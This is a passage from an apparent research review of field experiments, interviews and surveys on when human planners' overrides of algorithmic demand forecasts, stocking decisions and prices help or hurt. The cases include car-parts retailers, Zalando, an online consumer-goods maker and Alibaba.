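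Neither change showed managers how the software calculated a price. If the second one caused the increase, Zara got managers to rely on the system more without making its method more transparent. Managers could see more clearly what the system was designed to achieve and how well they were doing by that measure.

But all managers received both changes at the same time, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to use Zara's own countries as the comparison group. The managers in those countries had helped improve the screen and started from a higher level of acceptance. Franchise managers might have caught up with them anyway, although the analysis controls for the number of sales in which a manager had used the software.

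The breakdown by earlier behaviour needs particular caution. Acceptance rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had previously accepted the fewest recommendations and fell by 4.7 points among those who had accepted the most. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because a manager with an unusually low rate in one season will tend to be closer to the average in the next, even if the screen stays the same.

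### Planners choose which forecasts to change

Comparing forecasts that planners changed with those they left alone can be misleading, because planners may change the ones where the system is weakest. Suppose a planner reviews 1,000 forecasts and changes only the 50 that a local festival will affect. The system's forecasts for these 50 would have missed demand by an average of 30 units, and her changes reduce this to 20. The 950 unchanged forecasts miss by an average of 9. Her changes appear harmful because the changed forecasts have more than twice the error of the unchanged ones, even though she reduced their error by a third.

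Researchers can avoid this by comparing the planner's forecast with the system's for the same product and day. That shows whether her changes helped, but not whether she could have improved the 950 forecasts she didn't touch. If the company told her to change more, she would have to change forecasts for products she knows less about, and her success rate would probably fall. For the same reason, a planner whose changes help only half the time might do much better if she made fewer.

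Orders are harder to judge than forecasts. Once a store has ordered 14 portions, nobody can observe how many would have been left over if it had ordered 24. Özdemir and Tenhiälä therefore estimated two equations together, one for the decision to cut an order and one for the stockout. This method works best with factors that affect stockouts only by influencing the decision. They used package size, the variety of similar products and hot weather, among others. Hot weather is a questionable choice, since it may well change how many people want a ready-made meal. The unmeasured factors that made a cut more likely tended to make a stockout less likely, which suggests that some users could tell when demand was about to drop.

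Comparisons over time have a different problem, because much else changes while a company gets used to a system. The bakery's records span almost six years, and Zara's sales data grew from 56 countries to 84. A steady fall in overrides doesn't prove that planners have come to trust a model. Suppose one planner changes 10% of her forecasts and another changes 30%. If the second planner leaves and her replacement changes 10%, the average falls from 20% to 10% even though nobody has changed their mind about the model.

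Some overrides have little to do with the model. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who tended to set aside a model's stocking recommendations under pressure from independent store owners, which made the forecasts worse. The owners were careful with their cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. A log would record these overrides as rejected advice, just like those of a planner who distrusts a black box. Replacing the model with a moving average might not have prevented the managers' overrides.

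A company can avoid the selection problem by randomly choosing where people may override the system. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment in which a spare-parts retailer did this. Profit was 4.92% higher on average where merchants could change the forecasts used by the retailer's inventory algorithm.

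## Field experiments on whether human overrides improve results

Buyers who reject most of a system's proposals may be under-relying on it out of stubbornness, or the proposals may be bad. To find out which, several companies have randomly chosen where people could override the system or whether their overrides took effect.

### Car parts that an algorithm wanted to remove

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of car replacement parts. A car has about 30,000 parts, and most fit no other model, so demand for any one part is low. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, a typical retailer in this industry turns over its stock only about once a year. But customers whose car has broken down won't wait for a back order, so a store without the part loses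 the sale.

The retailer used an algorithm, which may not have been a neural network, to flag products that were wasting shelf space. The algorithm forecast demand for each product in each store from data that included local car registrations, the weather and the product's sales history. The buyers rejected more than half of the removals it proposed.

For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable, so on average the buyers should have accepted more removals.

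Although the buyers' overrides lowered profit by 5.77% overall, they raised it by more than 23% for products in the growth stage. They lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority. If growth-stage products brought in 5% of the profit, for example, overrides must have cut profit on everything else by about 7.3% to produce the overall loss. In that case, a retailer that allowed overrides only for growth-stage products would have gained about 1.2%.

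Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the exception to the buyers' private information. For example, a sensor for a two-year-old car sells poorly in parts stores because owners still go to a dealer for repairs under warranty, and the dealer gets the sensor from its manufacturer. The algorithm has only a short, weak sales history to work with. But the manufacturer also supplies the retailer, so a buyer can ask how many sensors the dealers are ordering. Interviews suggested that buyers routinely have such conversations.

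The experiment could test only the proposed removals that buyers rejected. When buyers accepted a removal, both groups of stores stopped selling the product, so there was no way to measure whether keeping it would have been profitable.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In the spare-parts experiment at the end of the previous section (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*), merchants could instead change the demand forecast, and the inventory algorithm then did the rest of the calculation. The 4.92% gain is relative to products for which the algorithm used its own forecast.

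Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report in a web appendix that the data covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants changed the forecasts of about 80% of established products, compared with about 5% for the grocery planners in the previous section. The merchants' overrides made money, although their frequency alone might have suggested severe algorithm aversion.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* lists three kinds of products that benefited most: those with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. Kesavan and colleagues connect these with motivation, opportunity and ability, respectively. Merchants have more reason to think hard about a high-margin product. A short sales history leaves them more to add, and a large supplier may be a better source of information.

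"High margin" here refers to a product's total margin, which is units sold times margin per unit. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by their total margin in the year before the experiment, so a filter that sold 1,000 units at a margin of $2 each would rank above a gearbox part that sold five at $100 each.

The top fifth of products by this measure accounted for 97% of the net benefit from merchants' adjustments. The same products brought in about 83% of the gross margin, so some concentration was to be expected. Further down the ranking, adjustments made little difference or did harm, and in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom they significantly reduced profit. If merchants had adjusted only the top three tenths, the retailer would have gained about 107% of the net benefit and saved the merchants a great deal of work. The 107% figure comes from choosing the best groups after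 seeing the results, so a company that tried the same rule would probably gain a little less.

### Why profit and accuracy diverged

The effects on forecast error differed from the effects on profit. The web appendix gives the average squared error, with forecasts scaled by the number of stores so that the groups can be compared:

| Products | Algorithm's forecast | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
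| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Large suppliers | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| Small suppliers | 3.12 | 3.04 |

Only the improvements for high-margin and new products were statistically significant. For large suppliers, profit rose without a significant gain in accuracy.

The established products help explain how profit can rise when average error hardly changes. Merchants reduced the error by 0.55 for high-margin established products and increased it by 0.53 for low-margin ones, though both changes are uncertain and only the first was significant, at the 10% level. The two changes nearly cancelled out in the average error but not in profit, because the products that got better forecasts earned far more than those that got worse ones. Profit on high-margin established products rose significantly, while the change for low-margin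 ones was close to zero.

Profit and accuracy can also diverge when ordering too much and ordering too little have different costs, as in the newsvendor example. A company that judged these merchants by their average error on established products would have concluded that their overrides were not worthwhile.

Kesavan and colleagues also work out how much a person has to know before adjusting a forecast reduces its error. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the final error is

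var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The second term is the noise added by changing forecasts at all. The third is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustments help only if the correlation between changes and errors is below −½ × (standard deviation of changes / standard deviation of errors). If the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 100 units and a planner's changes have one of 40, the correlation must be below −0.2. If the two standard deviations are equal, it must be below −0.5. Planners who make large changes therefore need much better information than those who make small ones.

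At the retailer, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance, but their correlation with the algorithm's errors removed 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,768. The changes were, on the whole, about the right size. Multiplying each one by 0.87 (2,065 / 2,361) would have reduced the variance the most, but that reduction would have been only about 2% larger.

### A neural network's forecasts for an online retailer

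Both car-parts experiments suggest that people should concentrate on new products, but an experiment with a neural network suggests the opposite. For *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (2023), Revilla, Saenz and colleagues worked with a multinational consumer-goods maker that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. The forecasts combined a neural network with ARIMA, a statistical method that predicts a series from its past values and errors.

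The company randomly assigned 1,888 products to three levels of human involvement for 50 weeks. For 873 products, the system worked alone. For 746, the company's 15 forecasters could intervene at two of the six stages of the process. At one stage they could correct how the system divided demand among regions and distribution centres, and at the other they could change the balance between the company's forecast and the retailer's. For the remaining 269, they could intervene at every stage.

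Revilla and colleagues counted a product as new if the company had launched it less than six months earlier. They report these average errors, where 1 means 100% of actual demand:

| | New, 2 weeks ahead | New, 13 weeks ahead | Established, 2 weeks ahead | Established, 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| People at two stages | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.35 |
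| People at all stages | 1.99 | 2.23 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

Full involvement more than doubled the error for new products at both horizons. For established products, it halved the 13-week error, but two-week forecasts were most accurate with limited involvement. Revilla and colleagues suggest that people mistake random movements for signals when they forecast only a short way ahead or have little history to go on, but that over a longer period they can use what they know about how demand for such a product develops.

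The evidence for new products is weaker than the sample size suggests. About 27% of all products were new, so the group with full human involvement probably contained only about 70 of them. Revilla and colleagues analysed only the last of the 50 weeks, which fell in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The 13-week measure is also ambiguous, because part of its description fits a ratio of forecast to actual demand. In that case, 1 would be perfect and 0.78 would mean a forecast 22% too low. The main conclusions would still hold, because 0.78 is closer to 1 than 1.59 is, and 2.23 is further from 1 than 1.05 is.

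### Discounts at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. Zalando uses deep learning to forecast weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. An optimisation program then chooses a discount of up to 70%. A category manager, who specialises in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, sees the resulting price and can propose a lower one but not a higher one. If the manager proposes no change, the algorithm's price takes effect.

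The staff who set discounts at Zalando may notice that a style is going out of fashion before it shows up in the data. But they set the same discount in all 25 countries where the company operates, because setting separate prices would take too much of their time. A coat that needs a discount in Spain is therefore also discounted in Sweden, even if it would sell there at full price.

Both experiments blocked the managers' discounts for a randomly chosen group of products and left the algorithm's prices in place. Beforehand, Huelden and colleagues ranked the discounts using the algorithm's own predictions of how the profit margin would differ between its price and the manager's. To limit the risk to the business, the first experiment included only the half that ranked worst. It covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and the managers didn't know about it. The second covered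 about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every discount in the treated group, whatever its rank. The effects of blocking on products that managers wanted to discount were:

| Discounts blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worse-ranked half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | −39% | −38% | −13% |
| Second experiment, worse-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% |
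| Second experiment, better-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The profit effects of −13% and +11% were not statistically significant, but the 32% loss was, so the better-ranked discounts made money for Zalando. Across all products, blocking had no significant effect on revenue or profit, partly because managers had discounted only about 7% of the products in each country.

The 237% figure should be interpreted with care, because even a small gain is a large percentage of a small starting profit. Suppose a shirt costs Zalando €29, and a manager cuts its price to €30 and sells 100, for a profit of €100. At €40 only 35 sell, but profit is €385. Profit has risen by 285%, though the shop has gained only €285 and sold 65 fewer shirts. The products in the first experiment seem to have had a similarly small starting profit, as half of them made a loss at the managers' prices.

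Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of statistical significance in the second experiment to its smaller sample. But sample size alone can't explain the difference in results, because the plausible range for the worse-ranked half runs from about −9% to +30%, far below the 237% in the first experiment. Differences in season or country, or the tiny profits in the first experiment, may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, 237% is a poor guide to what a company would gain from blocking its managers' worst ideas.

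Two weeks is also a short time to judge a clearance decision. Managers sometimes discount a product because Zalando has too much of it. Clothes that didn't sell at the algorithm's higher price may have needed an even bigger discount a month later, and the experiments ended too soon to include that cost.

The ranking did separate good discounts from bad ones, at least on average, but it is based on the forecasts the manager is trying to correct. If she knows that a style is no longer in demand and the forecast is still for strong sales, her useful discount will rank badly because it departs from the forecast.

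### When an override adds value

These results conflict in two places. Overrides reduced profit in the first car-parts experiment but raised it in the second. People also improved results for new car parts but worsened them for new consumer goods.

The kind of control people had may explain part of the first conflict. Suppose a part is worth stocking if a store can expect to sell at least two a year, and the algorithm forecasts sales of 0.5, 1.8 and 4 for three stores. A merchant learns from a supplier that demand will be 25% higher. If she can adjust the forecasts, she raises them to 0.6, 2.3 and 5, and the algorithm keeps the part in the second and third stores. If she can only reject the algorithm's decision to remove the part, she may also keep it in the first store, where expected sales are too low to justify it. Adjusting the forecasts lets the algorithm apply the same information store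 by store.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes FIND, a method that builds on the same division of work. Managers supply a forecast, which FIND corrects for their biases and turns into a probability distribution for demand. In eight experiments, it did better than both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones.

No company randomly assigned some people to change forecasts and others to change final decisions, so this explanation remains untested in the field. The two car-parts experiments also differed in their products. The first covered only products that the algorithm had recommended removing, where its advice was presumably well supported. The second covered a much wider range, including profitable established products on which merchants also did well. Access to the forecast is not enough to make overrides helpful, because the forecasters in Revilla and colleagues'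 study had it at every stage and still made the forecasts for new products far worse.

The second conflict may have more to do with how much information people had that the model lacked. The car-parts buyers could call a supplier and learn about repairs that no store had recorded. The consumer-goods forecasters also had information from other departments, but their system already received scheduled promotions and the retailer's own demand signals for the next 13 weeks, so they had less to add. "New" also meant different things in the two studies, since a car part can stay in its growth stage until warranties expire, while Revilla and colleagues' products stopped being new after six months.

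The results are also consistent with overrides helping where the model is weak. At the spare-parts chain, the algorithm's squared error was more than twice as high for new products as for established ones, and merchants removed most of the difference. In the Chinese experiment, full human involvement reduced the error only for established products at 13 weeks, where the system alone had done worst. Feddersen's online participants likewise improved Prophet's forecasts only where a simpler method would have beaten it. This suggests that the labels "new" and "uncertain" are imperfect guides to where a company's model is weak and its people have something to add.

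Other evidence is mostly consistent with the car-parts experiments' findings on unusual cases. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a thesis that includes a randomised field experiment, finds that a model usually sets more profitable prices than salespeople but that human judgement is better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. FM magazine describes records from a car-parts retailer where managers' overrides improved stocking decisions for new products and products with volatile demand. But the managers overrode the model needlessly in 38% of all decisions, and most of their overrides were mistakes.

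Average success rates are a poor guide to the financial value of overrides. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of products in data from six studies. A merchant with that record could still earn her company a good deal if she improves the forecasts for the products that earn the most.

### Opacity in these experiments

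Opacity can't explain the differences between these results, because none of the four studies of car parts, consumer goods and Zalando's prices varied what people knew about the model. Interviews at Zalando linked overrides to managers' distrust of an algorithm whose workings they couldn't see, but Huelden and colleagues didn't test whether explaining the algorithm would have changed the number or quality of the discounts. If opacity caused many of the overrides, some of the overrides it caused were profitable.

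According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, *The Power of Disagreement* (2025) reports a field experiment on loan applications that varied whether human evaluators received the algorithm's reasons and how much information the decision required. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four combinations, so people could improve on the algorithm even without its reasons. They improved results most when they noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's recommendations and overrode those recommendations.

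## Interviews, workplace observation and surveys

Field experiments can measure how an override affected profit, but to learn why someone made it, researchers have to ask people or watch them work. For example, the idea that allocators troubleshoot a rule they can understand came from interviews at Tapestry. Other researchers have worked inside a company for months, recorded people thinking aloud, or interviewed staff who had used one system for years.

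### Fashion buyers and a stock-planning tool

*The Algorithm and the Org Chart*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2024 conference, describes ten months at AlgoCo, a pseudonym for a large online clothing retailer. One of the researchers worked there as an unpaid programme manager while data scientists built a tool for the company's fashion buyers. She returned a year later for another month.

AlgoCo sent customers clothes picked to suit their style. One of its main measures was the keep rate, the number of customers who bought an item divided by the number who were sent it. Each season, its buyers decided which styles to stock and how many of each.

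The tool was an optimisation model, not a neural network. A buyer might request 20,000 denim items, 10% of them red, with the highest possible keep rate. Within seconds she had a list of recommended styles and quantities with their projected results. The same calculations had taken weeks in spreadsheets. She could then edit the list or compare it with other plans.

Buyers could also test the model without understanding its calculations. If a buyer wanted a limit such as the 10% of red items, a data scientist would suggest adding it to see what happened. Buyers found that limits they added on intuition lowered the projected performance of their plans.

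That result is partly guaranteed, however. An optimiser looks for the plan that scores best on its own estimates, and a limit only removes plans from the choice:

best projected score with a limit ≤ best projected score without it

Even a good limit can therefore never raise the projection. If a buyer knows that red is coming into fashion but the sales history doesn't show it yet, a limit based on that knowledge will look as if it makes the result worse.

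Such limits also don't appear in the usual records. A buyer who enters a limit of 10% red and accepts the resulting plan has overruled the model before seeing its recommendation, but the log shows no override.

The tool did not fit well with how AlgoCo divided its work. To buy 500,000 items for a quarter, the company might assign 100,000 to each of five teams and 20,000 to each of a team's five buyers. Each buyer had her own targets for revenue, profit margin and customer satisfaction. Managers had divided the work this way so that one person could handle each job. Most teams divided it by product, such as denim or knits, but the British team divided it by use, such as workwear or casual wear. The tool planned within one buyer's share, so its recommendations depended on how the work was divided.

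Suppose one buyer must order 1,000 tops and another 1,000 bottoms, and each item goes to one customer. Customers would keep 65% of the first 600 tops but only 45% of the next 400. They would keep 60% of the first 1,000 bottoms and 55% of the next 400. With separate plans, they keep

600 × 0.65 + 400 × 0.45 + 1,000 × 0.60 = 1,170 items

A joint plan would replace the last 400 tops with bottoms:

600 × 0.65 + 1,000 × 0.60 + 400 × 0.55 = 1,210 items

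The company gains 40 sales, but the first buyer now orders 600 items instead of 1,000. If she still has to meet her old revenue target, she has a good reason to resist the joint plan, no matter how well she understands the model.

AlgoCo's buyers and managers put up little resistance. The manager of the plus-size team agreed to try planning for the whole team, with the buyers adjusting the plan together instead of having individual buying targets. When the researcher came back after a year, however, AlgoCo had not reorganised the department or settled on new expectations for the buyers. The tool now did much of the manual calculation for the staff who set the buyers' targets, but they said they were busier than ever.

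An earlier dispute at AlgoCo shows that people can also reject a proposal they understand. The data scientists wanted to divide the women's department by customer age, which predicted the keep rate better than any other customer attribute. The department's executives preferred to divide it by price, and one doubted that tastes differed much by age. The executives' preference prevailed because it was their department.

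The researchers give several reasons for the lack of resistance to the tool. AlgoCo's reputation attracted people who were comfortable with algorithms, the data scientists developed the tool with the buyers, and the buyers kept control of their decisions. The researchers had also chosen AlgoCo because it had introduced algorithms successfully before, so other companies will probably have more trouble. The advantage of team-level plans was a projection. A joint plan can always be made identical to the separate ones combined, so its projected score can't be worse, whatever customers later buy.

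### Accepting a suggestion without a reason

In *Sensemaking and AI* (2026), di Prisco and Dello Russo studied what people do when an AI suggests something unexpected and doesn't explain it. They ran three experiments with number puzzles, so participants had no product knowledge to draw on.

In the first experiment, 193 employed graduates solved four puzzles online. The first three had answers that rose steadily. The researchers then told about half of the participants that their third answer was wrong, whatever they had written. The fourth puzzle asked for the missing numbers in 4, 12, _, 28, _. Adding eight each time gives 20 and 36. Some participants also saw an AI's suggestion of 40 and 36, and read that the tool had been right 70% of the time in earlier tests. The 93 people who saw the suggestion responded as follows:

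| Response | Participants |
|---|---|
| Rejected it after trying to make sense of it | 35 |
| Rejected it without much thought | 31 |
| Accepted it but couldn't explain it | 24 |
| Accepted it and could explain it | 3 |

Of the 27 people who accepted the suggestion, 24 couldn't say why it might be right. The odds of accepting it were about three times as high (plausible range 1.1 to 8.1) among people who had just heard that their third answer was wrong. They had presumably lost confidence in their own reasoning.

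The table leaves out 39 participants who could have opened the suggestion but never clicked on it. Counting them as rejections lowers the acceptance rate from 29% to about 20%.

The second experiment recorded 50 management students thinking aloud. Eleven accepted the AI's suggestion, and seven of them spent all their remaining time trying to justify it without looking for an answer of their own. One said, "I became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution". Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting", because the person stops solving the original problem and tries to explain the AI's answer.

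Thinking hard about a forecast may therefore not stop a planner from accepting a bad one. If the network forecasts 180 bottles of shampoo, she might spend ten minutes looking for an explanation, find a warm weekend, and never estimate demand herself. These students looked for stories that justified accepting a recommendation, unlike Tapestry's allocators, who made up stories to justify rejecting one.

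The third experiment tested how suggestions affected accuracy. All 163 participants were told that their third answer was wrong, and some then saw a suggestion that fitted no pattern. Only 65% of that group gave a valid answer, compared with 90% of those who saw no suggestion. Valid suggestions did not reduce accuracy, even when they were unexpected.

None of the suggestions in these experiments came with a reason, so the experiments can't show whether an explanation would have helped. It is also unclear whether a stockout has the same effect as a wrong answer in a puzzle. If it does, planners should accept more proposals after a stockout, but the supermarket staff studied by Özdemir and Tenhiälä changed slightly more of them, possibly because they didn't see the empty shelf as their own mistake.

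### Years of work with a planning system

Kahr and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. Although the experts could point out the system's faults, they had come to trust it. The logistics company DB Schenker supported the research.

Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust, as did its inconsistencies. Both made it harder for the experts to understand and control.

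Improving the network can also make a planner's own forecasts worse. Suppose the network forecasts 100 units for promotion weeks when customers buy 120. The planner learns to add 20% and gets these weeks right. Then the company retrains the network, which now forecasts 118. She adds her usual 20% and forecasts 142, which is 22 too many. Unless the company tells her about the change, she may find out only from the leftover stock, because she can't see changes in an opaque model as she could in a visible formula.

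The experts also overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. A stock planner might similarly spread a large delivery over two days because only one person is working in the stockroom. A log that compared only quantities and sales would record this as a mistake. Explaining the model to the planner wouldn't change her decision, and it probably shouldn't.

Interviews with long-term users could overstate how often trust grows, because people who disliked the system may have left or moved to other work. Growing trust also isn't a measure of how closely the experts followed the system. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), combined the interviews with laboratory experiments and found that trust and reliance developed differently over time. In one experiment, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks.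 Across the studies, early experiences sometimes anchored people's behaviour, so when an AI's performance changed, they relied on it too much or too little for a while. People also became more tolerant of a system's errors as they got used to it, which wasn't always justified.

### Having to explain a stockout

A planner who relies on an opaque forecast cannot explain it to her manager if the product runs out, so she may prefer her own estimate, which she can defend, even if she believes the network is more accurate.

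Her choice then depends on blame as well as accuracy:

expected blame = chance of a stockout × blame for each stockout

Suppose a shop runs out of stock in 10% of weeks if the employee who orders it follows the network's advice, and in 15% if she follows her own judgement. She can explain her own decisions but not the network's, and her manager blames her twice as much for a stockout she can't explain. Her expected blame is then 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 if she follows the network and 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 if she overrides it. She overrides it to avoid blame, even though this leads to more stockouts.

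If the company treats the network's forecast as the default, it may blame a planner twice as much for a stockout that follows an override. Her expected blame is then 0.10 if she follows the network and 0.30 if she overrides it. She would keep following it even if its stockout rate rose to 25%, well above her own.

The evidence that planners behave this way is mostly indirect. In *Trust in AI Recommendations in Supply Chain Planning*, Spiliotopoulou, van Jaarsveld and Tan note that planners remain responsible for outcomes and are free to adjust an algorithm's recommendations. Blame could matter in that situation, but the situation is a starting point of their research, not a finding. At AlgoCo, data scientists and executives recognised that team-level planning would change who was accountable for a decision. This shows concern about accountability, but not that the concern led to an override.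 Kahr and colleagues do document overrides made for social reasons, but these came from concern for colleagues rather than fear of blame.

None of these studies reports a planner rejecting an opaque forecast because she couldn't have defended it. Kotzian and colleagues' experiment with practitioners gives some reason to doubt that planners do this, since participants' use of a forecast didn't depend on how much they expected top management to trust its source.

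The puzzle experiments by di Prisco and Dello Russo included a mild form of accountability. In the first, the researchers told participants that a correct answer they couldn't explain would earn only half the bonus. Accepting an unexplained suggestion with a 70% chance of being right was therefore worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of the full bonus on average, so an answer they could explain was worth more if it had more than a 35% chance of being right. About a quarter of those who saw the suggestion still accepted it without an explanation. The penalty may have deterred others, but the experiment had no group without it for comparison. Losing a few cents is also very different from having to justify a bad decision to a manager.

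BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions* reports research suggesting that companies often penalise people who override an AI, even when the person's decision was better. The article is a second-hand account and opens with a medical example, so it is weak evidence about planners. If companies also penalise overrides in stock planning, fear of blame would make planners follow opaque forecasts more.

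### Surveys of senior managers

Between 11 November and 18 December 2025, Gartner surveyed 243 senior leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to MHL News, 83% of the organisations had spent at least $3 million on automating supply chain planning, including AI, and 51% had spent between $3 million and $10 million. These sums can be small relative to revenue, as $3 million is 0.03% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

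Gartner expects planning to become autonomous only gradually. It sees more potential for automation in replenishment and in deciding which orders to fill first. It expects people to keep making strategic decisions, such as where to put warehouses and how much stock to hold as a matter of policy. This forecast is Gartner's judgement, and the spending figures neither support nor contradict it.

Gartner (2026) separately surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025 and found that only 17% of organisations were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes around AI. AlgoCo's slow progress after its first ten months therefore doesn't look unusual.

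Gartner sells advice to companies that are considering such technology, so it benefits if they decide they need to prepare carefully. Software vendors also have their own interests. *Supply chain AI readiness lags behind widespread ambitions* (Singsit, 2026), an article about the planning-software company Kinaxis, names trust as a major hurdle to autonomous AI. A vendor may like this diagnosis because it places the problem with the users rather than the product. But when an executive complains that planners don't trust the system, the planners may be overriding it because it leaves out promotions.

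Senior leaders may not know how planners use the forecasting systems their company has bought. Planners at the European grocer rarely changed the system's forecasts, while merchants at the spare-parts retailer changed most of the forecasts for established products. An executive at either company could truthfully answer in a survey that an algorithm forecasts demand. Gartner itself advises leaders to check whether planners use new tools as intended or go back to the old ones.

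## Designing human oversight of forecasts

A company that gives planners a forecasting system has to choose the model, decide what to show planners about it and what they may change, and then check whether their changes help. Field studies have tested few of these choices directly, so much of the evidence comes from online experiments, simulations and neighbouring fields such as marketing.

### A simple rule, a network or a constrained network

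If a simple rule forecasts about as well as a neural network, a company has little reason to pay for the network. If the network forecasts better, keeping the rule means giving up some profit. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, calls this loss the cost of explanation and estimates it for a retailer that had mailed a $10 discount to randomly chosen households. The data cover 176,961 households.

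Zhang looked for the most profitable one-sentence rule for choosing which customers to mail a discount. The best rule had three clauses and selected, for example, customers who had spent a lot at Christmas but not in spring. It earned 38 cents more per customer than mailing the discount to everyone, and 23 cents (7.5%) less than the best black box, which used deep neural networks. The rule therefore captured 38 / (38 + 23), or about 62%, of the black box's gain over mailing everyone.

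In demand forecasting, the gap could be much larger than 7.5% or close to zero. The 7.5% figure also assumes that the company follows either policy exactly. If planners can override the forecasts, a rule that earns 7.5% less when followed exactly is the better choice only if overrides reduce the network's earnings by at least that much more. The evidence from Tapestry and Cologne suggests the opposite, since people there departed more from the method they could understand. A company can compare the models by running both on past seasons, but it needs a trial with planners to estimate the effect of overrides.

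Zhang also shows that a company that wants a simple rule should fit it directly to the data instead of simplifying a network it already has. A simplified copy is built to agree with the network as often as possible, but some disagreements cost more than others. Suppose one rule differs from the network on 20 products and loses €1 on each, while another differs on only five but loses €10 on each. The second rule is the more faithful copy, but it loses €50 instead of €20.

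*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise at Alibaba, where a neural network places orders for the Tmall shopping site but has to work with a stock target, like the formula in the H&M classroom experiment. The order is the target minus the stock on hand and on the way.

The network doesn't choose the target freely either. It chooses five coefficients, and the target is

target = a × recent demand + b × long-run demand + c × short-term forecast + d × long-term forecast + e

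Suppose the four demand figures for a product are 20, 16, 24 and 18 units a day, and the network sets the coefficients at 2, 1, 5, 3 and 10. The target is 40 + 16 + 120 + 54 + 10 = 240 units. With 150 units in the warehouse or on the way, the order is 90.

A planner can see that 240 units would last ten days at the short-term forecast, and she can check whether the 150 is correct, but she can't see why the network multiplied the short-term forecast by 5 instead of 3. That choice depends on about 190 inputs, and Alibaba's networks can have billions of weights. The network also receives the stock figures, so in principle it could learn to cancel out the subtraction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a policy that operators can read, but this is true only of the last two steps, not of the network.

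The constraints improved the results in a test on past data, in which Xie and colleagues trained the network by Alibaba's preferred method with and without them. Without the constraints, the share of days on which products ran out was 10.1 percentage points higher, and units stayed in stock about six days longer. The constraints prevent obvious blunders, such as a large order for a product that is already overstocked, which an unconstrained network has to learn to avoid. They helped much less with another training method.

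Alibaba's first live trial, in July 2024, reduced the time products spent in stock by 9.5 days and the stockout rate by 0.83%. But the company had picked products with severe stock problems, some of which would probably have improved anyway. The larger rollout in April 2025 is a better guide. Compared with a simulation of the old algorithms, time in stock fell by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no clear change in stockouts. Alibaba estimates the saving in capital costs at 13.3 million yuan a year (over $1.8 million, according to Columbia Business School).

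By October 2025 the network managed all the products that Alibaba itself stocks and sells on Tmall, more than a million product-warehouse combinations. Under the company's earlier system, human buyers had managed the top sellers. In the April rollout, the fastest-moving products improved most, by about four days for domestic goods. That improvement was measured against older algorithms, so it doesn't show that the network does better than the buyers did.

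Columbia Business School says that building business logic into AI makes it easier to trust, but Xie and colleagues measured neither trust nor overrides, so that claim is a guess. A visible target might reassure a planner or give her something to dispute, as the moving average did at Tapestry. The case for the constraints is that they improve orders and make training easier.

### What to put on the screen

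Listing a model's inputs has the best support, because knowing the inputs helped people decide when to depart from the model's demand predictions. Such a list is also easy to provide for any model. Explaining the whole method is riskier, at least for a simple model, because it lowered reliance on good advice in several experiments. The effect of giving reasons for individual forecasts is harder to assess, because few experiments with demand forecasts have separated it from the effect of the advice itself.

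Planners may also need feedback on their own performance. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which feedback on managers' own hiring performance raised the share who delegated to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. A forecasting screen could show a planner how often her last 50 overrides reduced the forecast error. Zara's second display change, which let managers compare their revenue with the previous year's, may have worked in a similar way.

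Another option is to turn what a network has learned into a short piece of advice. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) developed the method behind the virtual kitchen tip that the server should cook twice. They trained a neural network to play the game well, then compared its play with records of human players and searched for the single if-then rule that would help those players most.

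The search uses a quantity called Q, the total score a player can expect after taking a certain action in a certain situation and playing perfectly from then on. For every candidate tip, the method goes through the recorded games, replaces the players' actions wherever the tip applies, and adds up Q:

best tip = the one with the highest average of Σ Q(situation, action after applying the tip)

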